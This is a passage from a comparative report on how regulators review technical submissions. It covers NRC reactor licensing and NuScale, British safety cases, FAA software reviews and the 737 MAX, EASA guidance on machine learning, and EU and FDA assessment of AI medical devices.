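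The NRC's *Processing Requests for Additional Information* (2021) prescribes three parts for a request: the regulation or guidance that applies, a description of the problem and where it occurs in the application, and a statement of what information would resolve it. In a worked example about Section 12.2, a plant's operator, asking to change its licence, had listed 11 radioactive substances that it did not expect in the air of the fuel-handling area. The plant's existing safety report assumed that very small quantities of them were present. The reviewer cites the regulations on radiation exposure and the review plan's table of concentrations, points out the inconsistency, and explains that it matters because high concentrations could increase workers' doses or complicate refuelling.

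The staff also have rules on what they may not ask:

- They should not request information that the applicant has already filed, or a whole report when they need one figure from it.
- They may ask only for what they need to decide on the licence, and may not pursue "zero risk".
- They may not call something a "requirement" if it appears only in the review plan or a regulatory guide.

The last two come partly from the NRC's *Request for Additional Information Job Aid* (2018), a two-page summary for staff. It also tells reviewers not to judge the application in a request, since conclusions belong in the final evaluation. Reviewers may give examples of the kind of information they need, but they should not supply the answer. This rule seems wise, because an applicant that copies the reviewer's answer has not shown that it understands its own plant.

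The 2018 summary also forbids yes-or-no questions, but by 2021 the NRC allowed them for confirming specific facts. Reviewers often inspect an applicant's internal records during an audit, but the licensing decision has to rest on formally filed information. They may therefore ask the applicant to confirm a fact they saw, such as a system's maximum operating temperature. The applicant can do so in one line, whereas an open request to "provide analysis or justification" can produce a long reply and then another round of questions.

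Supervisors check each request before it goes out, and the NRC normally publishes it. Staff are supposed to write each one clearly enough for a member of the public to see what is missing and why it matters. These rules restrain the auditor as much as the applicant, which is unusual among the schemes covered so far.

The review ends with a safety evaluation report, in which the staff state whether there is "reasonable assurance of adequate protection" of public health and safety. The review plan breaks this standard into many narrower criteria, some of them numerical. No single number defines the standard, and the staff have to judge whether the whole application satisfies the law.

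### NuScale's first design certification

NuScale, an American company, designed a small reactor that circulates its cooling water without pumps. Each module would produce 50 megawatts of electricity, about a twentieth of the output of a large reactor. NuScale applied for certification at the end of 2016, and the NRC accepted the application in March 2017. Its staff finished their safety evaluation in August 2020, about 41 months later and within the 42-month schedule.

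NuScale says that its application had about 12,000 pages, that it made another two million pages available for audits, and that the work cost more than $500 million. The staff sent hundreds of requests for additional information, many containing several questions.

The most serious late dispute concerned boron, which operators dissolve in the cooling water because it absorbs neutrons and helps control the chain reaction. In an emergency, NuScale's reactor would cool itself by letting water boil in the core, condense on cooler surfaces and flow back. The boron mostly stays behind when the water boils, so the condensed water contains very little. If enough of this water entered the core at once, the chain reaction could restart.

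The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the NRC's panel of independent experts, pressed this point in 2020, near the end of the review. NuScale changed the design so that more boron would mix into the returning water. The committee then supported certification, but warned that the actions operators take to recover from such an event needed further attention.

The NRC wrote the *Standard Review Plan* for large reactors. It prepared special review standards for NuScale before the application arrived, but the boron problem still became a major issue only near the end of the review. A list of acceptance criteria is most useful for hazards that earlier designs have already revealed. For a new design, the NRC also needed experts who were free to look beyond the list. The same is probably true for AI, where people writing checklists have had much less experience to draw on.

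The staff also left open three questions about the design of some radiation shielding, possible leaks through a gas-monitoring system, and whether the steam generator tubes could withstand oscillations in the flow of water. Any company that wants to build the reactor has to resolve these in its own application. The NRC could thus approve most of the design even though the evidence did not cover all of it.

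The NRC certifies a reactor design by issuing a federal regulation, which requires public comment and a Commission vote. The staff finished its technical review of NuScale's design on schedule, but customers who wanted a certified design had to wait more than two years longer. The NRC published the regulation in January 2023, six years after NuScale applied.

### Britain's principles for inspectors

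Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) also publishes the guidance its reviewers use, the *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities*, but it does not prescribe a matching format for applicants. A site licence requires the operator, or licensee, to have arrangements for producing and assessing safety cases, and the licensee decides how to organise the argument. Even ONR's guide to the contents of a good safety case is written for inspectors, although licensees read it too.

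British law requires licensees to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable. They must adopt a safety measure unless the money, time or trouble it takes is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Many of ONR's numerical targets therefore have two levels. For people who work with radiation, the upper level is the legal limit of 20 millisieverts (a unit of radiation dose) a year and the lower one is 1 millisievert. A licensee whose doses fall between the two has to show that it could not reasonably reduce them further. Below the lower level, inspectors will not usually press for further reductions, though the legal duty remains.

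Under the American plan, an applicant who meets an acceptance criterion has normally dealt with that point, whereas a British licensee who meets the legal limit must still write an argument. The British approach is more demanding and makes it harder for a company to pass by filling in a template. But it also depends more on the skill of individual inspectors, and licensees can find it difficult to predict how much argument will be enough.

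ONR grades its questions when it assesses a new reactor design before anyone has chosen a site:

- **Regulatory query:** a request for clarification or more information, which does not necessarily imply a shortfall.
- **Regulatory observation:** a potential shortfall that will take new work to resolve. The designer has to produce a plan for resolving it, which ONR publishes.
- **Regulatory issue:** a shortfall serious enough to prevent approval of the design.

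In 2009, ONR's predecessor raised a regulatory issue about the European Pressurised Reactor, which EDF is now building at Hinkley Point. Inspectors were concerned that the computer systems that ran the plant were too closely connected to those that protected it, so that one fault might disable both. The designers, EDF and Areva, eventually added a backup safety system that did not use computers.

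These grades let the designer and the public see early which questions threaten the project. NRC requests all have the same form, so a reader has to work out from the text whether a request concerns a missing table or a flaw in the emergency cooling. The NRC asks its staff to explain the significance of each request, and it grades deficiencies at the acceptance check, but it does not carry those grades through the detailed review. An AI auditor could easily adopt the British labels while using an American checklist for the rest of the process.

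Britain lets applicants choose the form of their safety case, but this has not made licensing quick or cheap. In November 2025, a government taskforce led by the economist John Fingleton concluded that the country's nuclear regulation had become too complex and costly.

### Complaints about length, and the reforms of 2025 and 2026

American companies have long complained that NRC reviews are slow and that applications keep growing. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, made this complaint in its comments to the NRC on the 2018 guide. It said applications contained more than the NRC needed for its safety finding, and it blamed the review plan, requests for additional information and informal contacts with staff. It asked the agency to go through every section of the plan and remove anything unnecessary.

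The NRC replied that it "partially" disagreed, because the comment did not concern the guide under revision. It said it would seek the industry's views on future changes to the plan, and mentioned an initiative to focus the plan on reasonable assurance. This did not really answer the complaint. The rules against asking for whole reports or pursuing zero risk are a better response, but they limit only what reviewers ask. An applicant may still add 50 pages in advance because a previous applicant was asked about the subject.

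President Trump ordered a much larger revision in May 2025. Executive Order 14300 requires the NRC to rewrite its regulations and guidance and to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, an advocacy group, made more modest proposals in *Advancing Regulatory Efficiency* (2025). It asked that published schedules include the commissioners' own review time, which is sensible given how NuScale had to wait after the staff had finished.

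The NRC proposed its main package in July 2026, in *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, and estimated that it would save the agency and industry $1.86 billion. Applicants could propose their own risk-based or performance-based acceptance criteria in place of existing prescriptive ones, and could depart from the NRC's general design criteria without applying for an exemption. Reducing the need for exemptions is a recurring theme of the package, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026). A separate NRC list of rule amendments includes ending the requirement that applicants compare their designs with the *Standard Review Plan*. That would remove the main legal reason for writing applications to match the reviewer's plan, though many applicants would probably still do so because they know reviewers use it.

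These changes would bring the American system closer to the British one by giving developers more freedom to choose their argument. But unfamiliar arguments are harder to review, and the executive order gives reviewers less time. If an applicant proposes its own criterion, the staff have to decide whether it is strict enough before deciding whether the design meets it. The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026), a policy group, warns that the changes must not damage public confidence in the NRC's independent oversight.

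The agency had completed several smaller reforms by late 2026. One lets applicants use test data from demonstration reactors run under the Departments of Energy and War, but they must identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026). This condition is reasonable, and an auditor should impose the same one if the press company submits trials from another factory. Another rule starts public hearings on contested points while the staff are still reviewing the application. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule* (2026), the NRC hopes to finish most hearings in about a year and has not changed the safety standards applicants must meet.

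Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the NRC also narrowed the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to safety-significant matters, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies. NuScale's first reactor would almost certainly have qualified for review. Designs that resemble an approved reactor but differ in a detail nobody has yet recognised as important will be harder cases, because someone will have to decide that they are novel before the committee reviews them.

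## Aircraft software and machine learning in aviation

Aviation authorities, unlike the NRC, review software in stages while the manufacturer is still developing it. The developer guideline is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011 with its European counterpart, EUROCAE. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gives its reviewers separate instructions in Order 8110.49 and a 2004 job aid called *Conducting Software Reviews Prior to Certification*.

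DO-178C has no legal force by itself. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) explains that authorities recognise such standards as an acceptable way to comply, then agree with each applicant on which standards to use.

### Criticality levels and objectives

The manufacturer first analyses what would happen if each function of the aircraft failed or gave a wrong output. The worst effect determines the software's design assurance level, and that level determines how many of DO-178C's objectives the developer must meet.

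| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Highest acceptable failure rate per flight hour | Objectives | Objectives that need an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous, such as serious injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | 1 in 100,000 | 62 | 5 |
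| D | Minor, such as a slight increase in workload | 1 in 1,000 | 26 | 2 |
| E | No effect on safety | No limit | 0 | 0 |

The failure rates apply to aircraft systems and their hardware. According to *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025), the standards intentionally avoid failure probabilities for software. Engineers can measure how fast a pump wears out, but a programming error gives the same wrong answer whenever the same conditions occur. DO-178C therefore calls for more rigorous development at higher levels. At level C, for example, the tests must run every statement in the program. At level B they must also take every branch in both directions, and at level A they must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

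Much of the work concerns traceability. Suppose an aircraft must warn its crew if it descends below 500 feet with the landing gear up. At level A, the developer links this system requirement to a high-level software requirement, then to a detailed one, and finally to the lines of code that implement it and the tests that check them. The links must also work in reverse, from the code back to the requirement. Zietsman (2026) points out in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* that code with no requirement behind it counts as a finding even if it works correctly.

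### The four stages of involvement

The first stage is a planning review. The developer submits a Plan for Software Aspects of Certification, which gives the software's level and describes how the developer will meet each objective. The developer also submits more detailed plans for development, testing, version control and quality assurance. The reviewer checks whether a team that followed these plans would meet all the objectives. Mistakes are easy to fix at this point because little or no code exists.

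The development review usually takes place once the developer has finished and checked at least half of the requirements, design and code. The reviewer traces some requirements down to the code, then traces some code back up to the requirements. For the landing gear warning, the reviewer might find that the code uses 400 feet where the requirement has 500, or that someone added a mute button without a requirement for it.

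The verification review takes place when about half of the testing material is ready. The developer supplies test cases, procedures, results and an analysis of how much of the code the tests have run. The reviewer looks for tests of abnormal conditions, such as an altimeter that stops sending readings, and checks that the people required to work independently of the programmers did so.

At the final certification review, the developer submits a Software Accomplishment Summary, which compares the finished work with the original plan and lists any faults that remain. A configuration index identifies the exact version of every file. The reviewer confirms that the developer has closed the earlier findings and that the aircraft can safely fly with the remaining faults.

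The FAA's order defines a finding as a failure to show compliance with an objective, a narrower category than the NRC's requests for additional information. Reviewers can also record an observation, which is a suggested improvement that the developer may ignore. The distinction is useful because developers can see at once which problems they must fix to get approval.

The FAA doesn't carry out all four reviews itself on every project. Its involvement depends on the software's level and the developer's experience, and it can leave much of the work to people who act on its behalf.

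### Delegation to the manufacturer's employees

US law allows the FAA to delegate certification work to private individuals and companies. Traditionally, the FAA appointed individual engineers, many of whom worked for the manufacturer whose designs they checked. In 2009 it gave Boeing an Organization Designation Authorization, which let the company select a unit of its own employees to determine compliance on the FAA's behalf.

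The practical case for delegation is that Boeing's engineers understand its aircraft better than most outsiders could, and the FAA has never had enough staff to check every drawing and test. At the time of the 737 MAX, roughly 1,500 Boeing employees worked in the unit, and the FAA office that supervised them had fewer than 50 people. But members of the unit depended on Boeing for their pay and careers, which created a stronger conflict of interest than when a company pays an outside auditor.

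The FAA usually keeps the riskiest subjects for itself at the start of a project and delegates more as it gains confidence. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX, according to the inspector general of the US Department of Transportation.

### How the arrangement failed on the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX's engines were larger and mounted further forward than those on earlier 737s, which made the nose rise too easily in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail.

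The version that Boeing first described to the FAA worked only at high speed in unusually sharp manoeuvres and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Boeing rated an unintended activation in normal flight as "major" because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and counter it within a few seconds.

In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and let it move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, about four times the previous limit. The system still relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Boeing did not submit certification documents describing the change. The inspector general found that the FAA's flight test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the people who decided on pilot training did not. The same month, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the aircraft asked the FAA's training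 staff to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and they agreed.

The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. On each of two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from a single sensor caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

The MCAS software did what its requirements specified. A reviewer who traced every line of its code would probably have found nothing wrong, because the mistakes were in the requirements and in the assumptions behind the hazard rating. Manufacturers assess both under separate guidelines for whole aircraft systems. If Boeing had given an unintended activation the highest hazard rating, it could hardly have justified relying on one sensor.

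Boeing had some evidence for a higher rating. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended activation and judged the result catastrophic. Investigators for the House of Representatives found that at least four Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew of the test and did not report it to the agency. This is stronger evidence against the delegation system than the number of delegated plans, because people whose job was to represent the FAA had the information it needed. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing also admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA's training staff about MCAS, although a jury later acquitted the only one charged.

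Congress kept delegation but restricted it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Manufacturers must now give the FAA the details and failure modes of any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew. The FAA may not delegate findings on critical design features until it has reviewed the assumptions about how pilots will behave. It must also approve the members of a company's certification unit. The law forbids the company to interfere with their work, and they may contact the FAA directly.

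These rules address the specific failures well, but the members still work for the manufacturer. An expert panel created by the same law reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised its unit and reduced opportunities for retaliation. The panel thought some remained, particularly in decisions on pay and in the ranking of employees for furlough.

### Why tracing fails for a trained network

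Line-by-line tracing depends on each requirement having code that implements it. In a neural network, the code mostly multiplies and adds numbers, and the behaviour depends on parameters that the network learns from examples. Durand and colleagues explain that there may be millions of these parameters, and that different subsets matter for different inputs. An engineer can't point to the ones that detect a runway in rain, or show that none of them produces behaviour that no requirement calls for.

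Zietsman attributes the problem partly to randomness, because some AI systems can give different answers to the same question. That applies to chatbots, but not to the networks that developers propose for cockpits, which normally stop learning before they enter service. Pai notes that such a network always gives the same response to the same input. The difficulty is that nobody can predict from the requirements which inputs it will get wrong.

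Durand and colleagues propose tracing the data instead. The developer would keep every image under version control, along with its label, time and location. A separate quality team would hold a "certification set" that the programmers never see. Durand and colleagues treat the network as a black box and argue that certification does not require explaining its inner layers. The minimum record would then be the finished model and the certification set. Nessler and colleagues take a similar position, but Europe's aviation authority wants to see much more of the development process.

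### EASA's concept paper and the W-shaped process

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in 2024. It contains objectives for applicants and suggestions for meeting them, and it covers two levels of AI. At level 1 the system assists a person, and at level 2 it works with a person and can take decisions or actions under human oversight. These levels are separate from the lettered software levels in DO-178C, so a level 1 system could contain level C software.

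The main idea is "learning assurance", which extends the developer's duties to the data and the training. EASA and a company called Daedalean had earlier worked out a W-shaped process for this. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design on the way down and testing on the way up. The W consists of two Vs:

1. In the first V, the developer sets requirements for the data and the model, collects the data, trains the model and tests it, repeating these steps until the performance is good enough.
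2. In the second V, the developer converts the trained model into software for the aircraft's computer, tests it again there and integrates it with the rest of the system.

The second V is necessary because the conversion can change the model. For example, an aircraft computer may store the parameters less precisely than the machine that trained them, which could alter some outputs.

The objectives require the developer to estimate how well the model will perform on new inputs, with a numerical bound on the error. The developer must also test the model against its requirements and check that it still works under small disturbances and rare conditions. These objectives all refer to an "operational design domain", the aviation term for what TÜV Austria calls the application domain.

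The guidance above is all for the developer. For authorities, EASA (2026) offered a short list of questions in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. An authority might ask how the developer selected and labelled its data, whether the evidence covers abnormal conditions, and how the operator will notice if performance declines. It should also consider which evidence it can review itself and which needs an independent assessment. These are good opening questions, but the list sets no pass marks and does not specify how many samples to inspect. It is much less useful to a reviewer than the FAA's job aid for ordinary software.

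### The draft standard and the proposed rules in late 2026

A joint working group of EUROCAE and the American body SAE has been writing an industry standard for machine learning in aviation, numbered ED-324 by EUROCAE and ARP6983 by SAE, since 2019. The group hopes that authorities will accept it as a means of compliance, as they do DO-178C. According to Zietsman, the new standard differs from DO-178C in that it requires the developer to define the operating domain completely, trace the origins of the data and model, and show statistical limits on performance.

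The standard, ED-324, is late. EUROCAE released a draft for comment in August 2025 and received extensive responses. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gave the third quarter of 2026 as the target for publication, but the working group's page still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026 and another meeting on 7 December.

EASA's rules are also unfinished. In November 2025 it published a first proposal, NPA 2025-07, with general requirements for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. The proposal refers to the draft of ED-324, so a delay to that standard may also affect the rules. According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), comments closed in March 2026 and EASA had not published its responses by September. A second proposal will adapt the requirements to particular areas of aviation. EASA planned it for 2026, according to Unmanned Airspace's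 *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*.

In June 2026 EASA proposed a third issue of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. It would extend the guidance to harder systems, including those that use reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and level 3 applications, where the human user may be far away or absent (EASA, 2026). Until the standard and the rules are final, a company that wants to certify a neural network will have to negotiate much of its approach with the authority.

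### A collision-avoidance network and EASA's objectives

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) applies many of the objectives in the 2024 concept paper to a set of neural networks that advise pilots on how to avoid another aircraft. ACAS X, the planned successor to today's TCAS II, does this with a table that gives the best action for each combination of positions and speeds. Even a reduced version of the table needs at least 4 gigabytes of memory, while a recent flight management computer has about half a gigabyte. A neural network can learn the table and take up far less memory, but it will get some entries wrong.

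Christensen and colleagues used simplified, open-source versions of the system, with 40 small networks for turns and nine for climbs and descents. They ran the networks on all of the roughly 39 million entries in the tables. Wherever a network's output differed from the table's, they stored the correct answer in a smaller table, the "safety net". In operation, the system checks the safety net first and uses the network only if it finds no entry there.

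The networks for turns were right on 99.65 per cent of entries, and those for climbs and descents on 97.77 per cent. The combined systems took up about 5 and 223 megabytes, small enough for the flight computer. Each answer took less than a tenth of a millisecond on a desktop workstation, and ACAS X needs only one answer a second.

| EASA's objective | Evidence from the networks |
|---|---|
| Give a numerical bound on errors with new inputs (LM-04) | No errors remain at any point in the table after correction |
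| Test the trained model against its requirements (LM-10) | The requirement is to match the table, and the test covered every entry |
| Test the model in adverse conditions (LM-13) | The test included all rare combinations in the table, and a range check can detect inputs outside it |
| Test the model as implemented for use (IMP-11) | The same exhaustive comparison |

The evidence for the first two objectives is unusually strong. Christensen and colleagues trained and tested the networks on the same data, which would normally invalidate the result but is acceptable here because the table contains every input the system will look up. The last match is weaker because they ran the networks on a workstation, not an aircraft computer.

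Real aircraft also fly between the points in the table, so the system rounds their positions and speeds to the nearest point. The guarantee does not establish that the resulting advice is right for the actual position. At large differences in altitude, neighbouring points are 1,000 feet apart. An earlier study by other researchers proved agreement across continuous regions, but only for a much smaller set of situations. The simplified system for turns also assumes that both aircraft fly at 200 feet per second (about 118 knots), whereas the full standard covers speeds up to 600 knots. Christensen and colleagues estimate that each part of the full system for turns would have about 1.2 billion states instead of 53,792. They don't present their file sizes as a forecast for a certified product.

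They do not assign the networks a criticality level. A wrong instruction could steer an aircraft towards the other one, and the software for today's TCAS II is developed to level B, so a production version would probably need at least that level. They also matched the evidence to the objectives themselves, and an authority's reviewer might well accept the exhaustive test but still raise a finding about the rounding.

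### Cameras and the higher criticality levels

A safety net needs a complete table of correct answers, which does not exist for camera images. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) describes a network that recognises airport signs and can warn pilots who are about to taxi into a prohibited area. The developers first showed that a version of the system met the objectives for level D. They then reached level C by adding safeguards to the system's architecture and using assurance methods specific to machine learning. If the same network helped to steer a pilotless aircraft, it could need level B or A.

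Pai uses a similar system to show how a safety target for an aircraft becomes a performance target for a model. The pilot is still watching for signs, so a missed warning counts as a minor failure, which has a limit of one in 1,000 flight hours. After allowing for other causes of failure and an average of two signs per flight, Pai calculates a limit of 2 in 10,000 for the part that detects signs.

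A single image can have a much higher error rate, because the system examines 12 images before it decides. Suppose it needs to find the sign in at least six of them, and the network misses it in 12 per cent of images. If the misses are independent, the chance of seven or more is

Σ C(12, *i*) × 0.12ⁱ × 0.88¹²⁻ⁱ, for *i* from 7 to 12,

which comes to about 1.6 in 10,000 and meets the target. But, as with the grey gloves, the misses will often have a common cause, such as mud on the sign or low sun behind it. In the worst case all 12 images fail together, and the system misses 12 per cent of signs.

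The developer therefore has to test whole encounters with signs. The number of independent encounters needed without a miss is about three divided by the permitted error rate. A limit of 2 in 10,000 requires about 15,000 encounters, which is expensive but possible. For a catastrophic failure, the limit is one in a billion flight hours, which requires three billion hours, or more than 300,000 years of flying. Developers of vision systems can avoid some of this testing by adding conventional safeguards. In an illustrative analysis by Durand and colleagues, failure to detect a runway is only a level C event, with a limit of one in 10,000 approaches, because other systems monitor the network's output and the network never controls the aircraft directly.

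## AI medical devices

Hospitals already use many learned models of the kind that aviation authorities are still deciding how to approve. By July 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had publicly listed more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, most of them for reading medical images. The FDA reviews devices itself, as the NRC reviews reactors. In the European Union, the manufacturer hires a notified body, a private organisation that a member state has designated to assess products before sale. All 51 notified bodies for medical devices and laboratory tests answered a survey by the Austrian National Public Health Institute (2026).

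Suppose a company makes software that uses an ultrasound recording to estimate a patient's ejection fraction, the share of the blood in the heart's main pumping chamber that leaves it with each beat. A low value can lead a cardiologist to recommend an implanted defibrillator, so a wrong estimate could harm the patient.

### The technical file in Europe

The EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) sorts devices by risk into classes I, IIa, IIb and III. Most manufacturers of class I devices assess their own products. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023), software that makes diagnostic or treatment suggestions regularly falls into class IIa or higher, so a notified body must assess it. The ejection fraction software would probably be in class IIb, because an error could lead to unnecessary surgery.

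The manufacturer has to compile a technical file, whose contents the MDR lists in two annexes.

| Part of the file | What the manufacturer supplies | What the notified body checks |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Intended purpose, patients, users, compatible scanners, risk class | Whether the class is right and the evidence covers everyone the description includes |
| Label and instructions | How to use the software, its limits and remaining risks | Whether a cardiologist could learn from them when not to rely on it |
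| Design and manufacture | How the company built the model, and which suppliers it used | Whether the company controls the work it outsources |
| Safety and performance requirements | A list of the legal requirements that apply, with the document that proves each one | Whether those documents really prove it |
| Risk management | Hazards, safeguards, and the balance of benefit and risk | Whether the company missed a hazard or accepted too much risk |
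| Verification and validation | Software tests and clinical evidence | Whether the results support the medical claim |
| Surveillance plan | What data the company will collect after sale, and what will trigger action | Whether the company would notice if the model got worse |

The fourth row links the parts of the file, much as traceability does in aircraft software. For example, one requirement is that software must perform repeatably and reliably. The company would list this requirement, explain which tests show that the software meets it, and cite the exact report and version.

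The notified body also audits the company's quality management system, which includes its procedures for design, testing and complaints. It reads the technical file of every class III product, but only a sample of the files for classes IIa and IIb. It sends the manufacturer questions about any gaps, and people who took no part in the review make the final decision. Notified bodies can attach conditions to a certificate, such as a further study, but *Survey of Notified Bodies reveals very limited use of conditional certification* (2025) found that they rarely do so for high-risk devices. Yet a condition with a deadline would suit a model that works well in the tested hospitals but has little evidence from elsewhere.

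Certificates expire after five years at most. The European Commission wants to abolish this limit and have notified bodies conduct periodic reviews proportionate to risk, as Taylor (2026) reports in *Notified bodies propose changes to Commission plan for risk-adaptive device surveillance*. This could be an improvement for AI if the reviews happen more often than every five years, since a hospital may replace its scanners well before then. The AI Act will add duties for most AI devices from August 2028.

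### The notified bodies' questionnaire

The MDR's software requirements apply to any program and don't explain how to judge training data or a test set. Germany's notified bodies filled this gap with a list of questions, first published in November 2020. Team-NB's *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Devices* (2024) is the current version. The German group and the European association of notified bodies wrote it together because the committee of national device authorities had asked them for common guidance to help manufacturers apply. The list is public, so manufacturers can use the auditors' questions as instructions. TÜV Austria's audit catalogue is private, so it doesn't give developers this help.

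The questions cover a product's life from intended use to withdrawal from the market. Most begin "Does the manufacturer", and many cite a section of the MDR or a standard. Three show what an auditor might expect from the ejection fraction company.

- "Can the manufacturer reproduce the test and validation results?" The company needs to have kept the exact model, code, software libraries and test data. An auditor could pick one figure from the file and ask the staff to produce it again.
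- "Does the manufacturer investigate and rule out the possibility of label leakage?" Label leakage means that the input gives away the answer. Hospital staff sometimes type their own measurement onto an ultrasound image, and a model could learn to read the number instead of examining the heart. Good evidence would be a procedure for removing on-screen text, and a test showing that it worked.
- The third concerns whether users "blindly trust the product or check the results". The company could give cardiologists a set of cases that includes some deliberately wrong estimates, and record how many they accept.

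*AI meets Medtech*, a guide for small manufacturers by the Bavarian innovation agency Bayern Innovativ and its partners, puts the questions in a preparation table, with the evidence that would answer each one and some practical advice. It tells companies to put a documented answer to every relevant question in the product file, because auditors will ask them in this or a similar form. It also warns that preparing to collect data can take 10 to 20 months. A company that first reads the questionnaire a few weeks before its audit can still improve its paperwork but will not have time to collect images from another hospital.

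The guide recommends a "structured dialogue" with the notified body before submission. The law permits such a meeting, in which the notified body gives practical advice on the submission and the audit. The advice can't go much further, because notified bodies may not act as consultants to the manufacturers they assess.

### From the Johner guideline to the questionnaire

The questionnaire grew out of a guideline by the Johner Institute, a German consultancy for device manufacturers. Johner and Molnar (2019) wrote this document, *Guideline for Manufacturers of Medical Devices using Machine Learning*, for both manufacturers and notified bodies because there was no official standard. Two of their co-authors, Andreas Purde and Abtin Rad, worked for TÜV SÜD, a large notified body, and both are also named on the 2024 questionnaire.

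The guideline consists of statements that an auditor can mark as met or not met, such as that the manufacturer has listed every role concerned with AI. The notified bodies turned these statements into questions, keeping much of the wording. They replaced most of the comments beside them with references to laws and standards. The references give the auditor's grounds for asking, but the comments often explained what a good answer looked like. In one comment, the medical goal is for 95 per cent of radiologists using the software to detect a cancer, and the company derives from this that the algorithm itself must find 97 per cent. In the 2024 questionnaire, the notified bodies still ask for requirements derived from the intended use, but they leave out this example.

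Some questions cite neither a law nor a standard, including five of the eight on how people label the data. A manufacturer who disagrees with an auditor on one of these could fairly ask where the requirement comes from. Notified bodies would do well to adopt the NRC's rule against calling guidance a requirement. Team-NB does say the document is neither complete nor mandatory.

A bigger weakness is that the questions set no pass marks. They place requirements on the manufacturer's processes, not on the product, on the theory that only a sound process can make an AI device safe. For instance, the manufacturer has to justify its number of test records, but the questions set no minimum. Two notified bodies could therefore disagree as easily as two Maltese auditors, and only the clinical evidence in the file can show that a sound process has produced a mediocre model.

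The notified bodies are strictest about devices that keep learning after sale. The 2019 guideline's criteria for these devices included showing, with figures, that the balance of risk and benefit was better than for a fixed model. By 2024 they had found that manufacturers struggled to prove conformity. They now consider these devices uncertifiable unless the manufacturer can keep the device within the range validated in its file.

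### The PIP breast implants

All of this assumes that the product on sale is the one in the file. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants under a certificate from TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body separate from TÜV Austria. The file described an approved medical silicone, but for years PIP filled most of its implants with a much cheaper industrial silicone that it mixed itself. French inspectors discovered this in March 2010, by which time roughly 300,000 women or more in about 65 countries had PIP implants.

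TÜV Rheinland had assessed the design file and the quality system, and it made eight visits to the company between 1998 and 2008, all announced in advance. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later told police that he had ordered his staff to hide all traces of the unapproved gel before them. The auditors never tested an implant or checked the company's purchasing records, which might have shown that PIP was buying far too little of the approved gel for the number of implants it made. A French court convicted Mas of fraud in 2013 and sentenced him to four years in prison.

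Patients also sued TÜV Rheinland, and the courts disagreed about what it should have done. A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, argued that checking the delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But if a notified body had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. Schmitt lost her case in Germany that year because nobody had shown that TÜV Rheinland had such evidence. In a different case in 2020, Germany's highest civil court held that a notified body's duties protect patients, who can claim damages if it neglects them. The Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021.

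The 2017 ruling seems a fair reading of the law at the time, but it shows how little that law required. An auditor who waits for evidence of fraud before looking at the product is unlikely to find any, because the manufacturer supplies nearly everything the auditor sees. The MDR now requires notified bodies to audit each manufacturer at least once a year and, at least once every five years, to arrive unannounced and test a sample of the devices or of the production process.

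An AI manufacturer could commit a similar fraud by certifying one model and selling another, or could accidentally make the same switch through a careless update. The questionnaire covers this risk with a question about how the manufacturer ensures that customers receive only the intended files, in the intended version. But the answer only describes a procedure, and PIP also had procedures when it committed its fraud. Software is much easier to check than silicone implants, because an auditor could obtain a copy from a hospital without warning the manufacturer and compare its digital fingerprint with that of the certified version in a few minutes.

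### Submission and review at the FDA

At the FDA, the developer and auditor can have much of their conversation before the formal review. A company may send written questions about its plans, free of charge, and ask for a meeting. The FDA aims to give written feedback within 70 days. The ejection fraction company could describe a proposed test on 400 patients from three hospitals and ask whether this would be enough. If the reviewers want a fourth hospital, the company could find out before it pays for an expensive study. The FDA's advice isn't binding, but staff try not to change it unless new information comes up.

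The FDA addresses its guidance to both industry and its own staff, so developers and reviewers work from the same text. According to the Johner Institute's summary of the January 2025 draft guidance on AI devices, a submission should describe the model, how the manufacturer collected and labelled the data, how the device performs in subgroups of patients, how users interact with it, and how the manufacturer will monitor it after sale.

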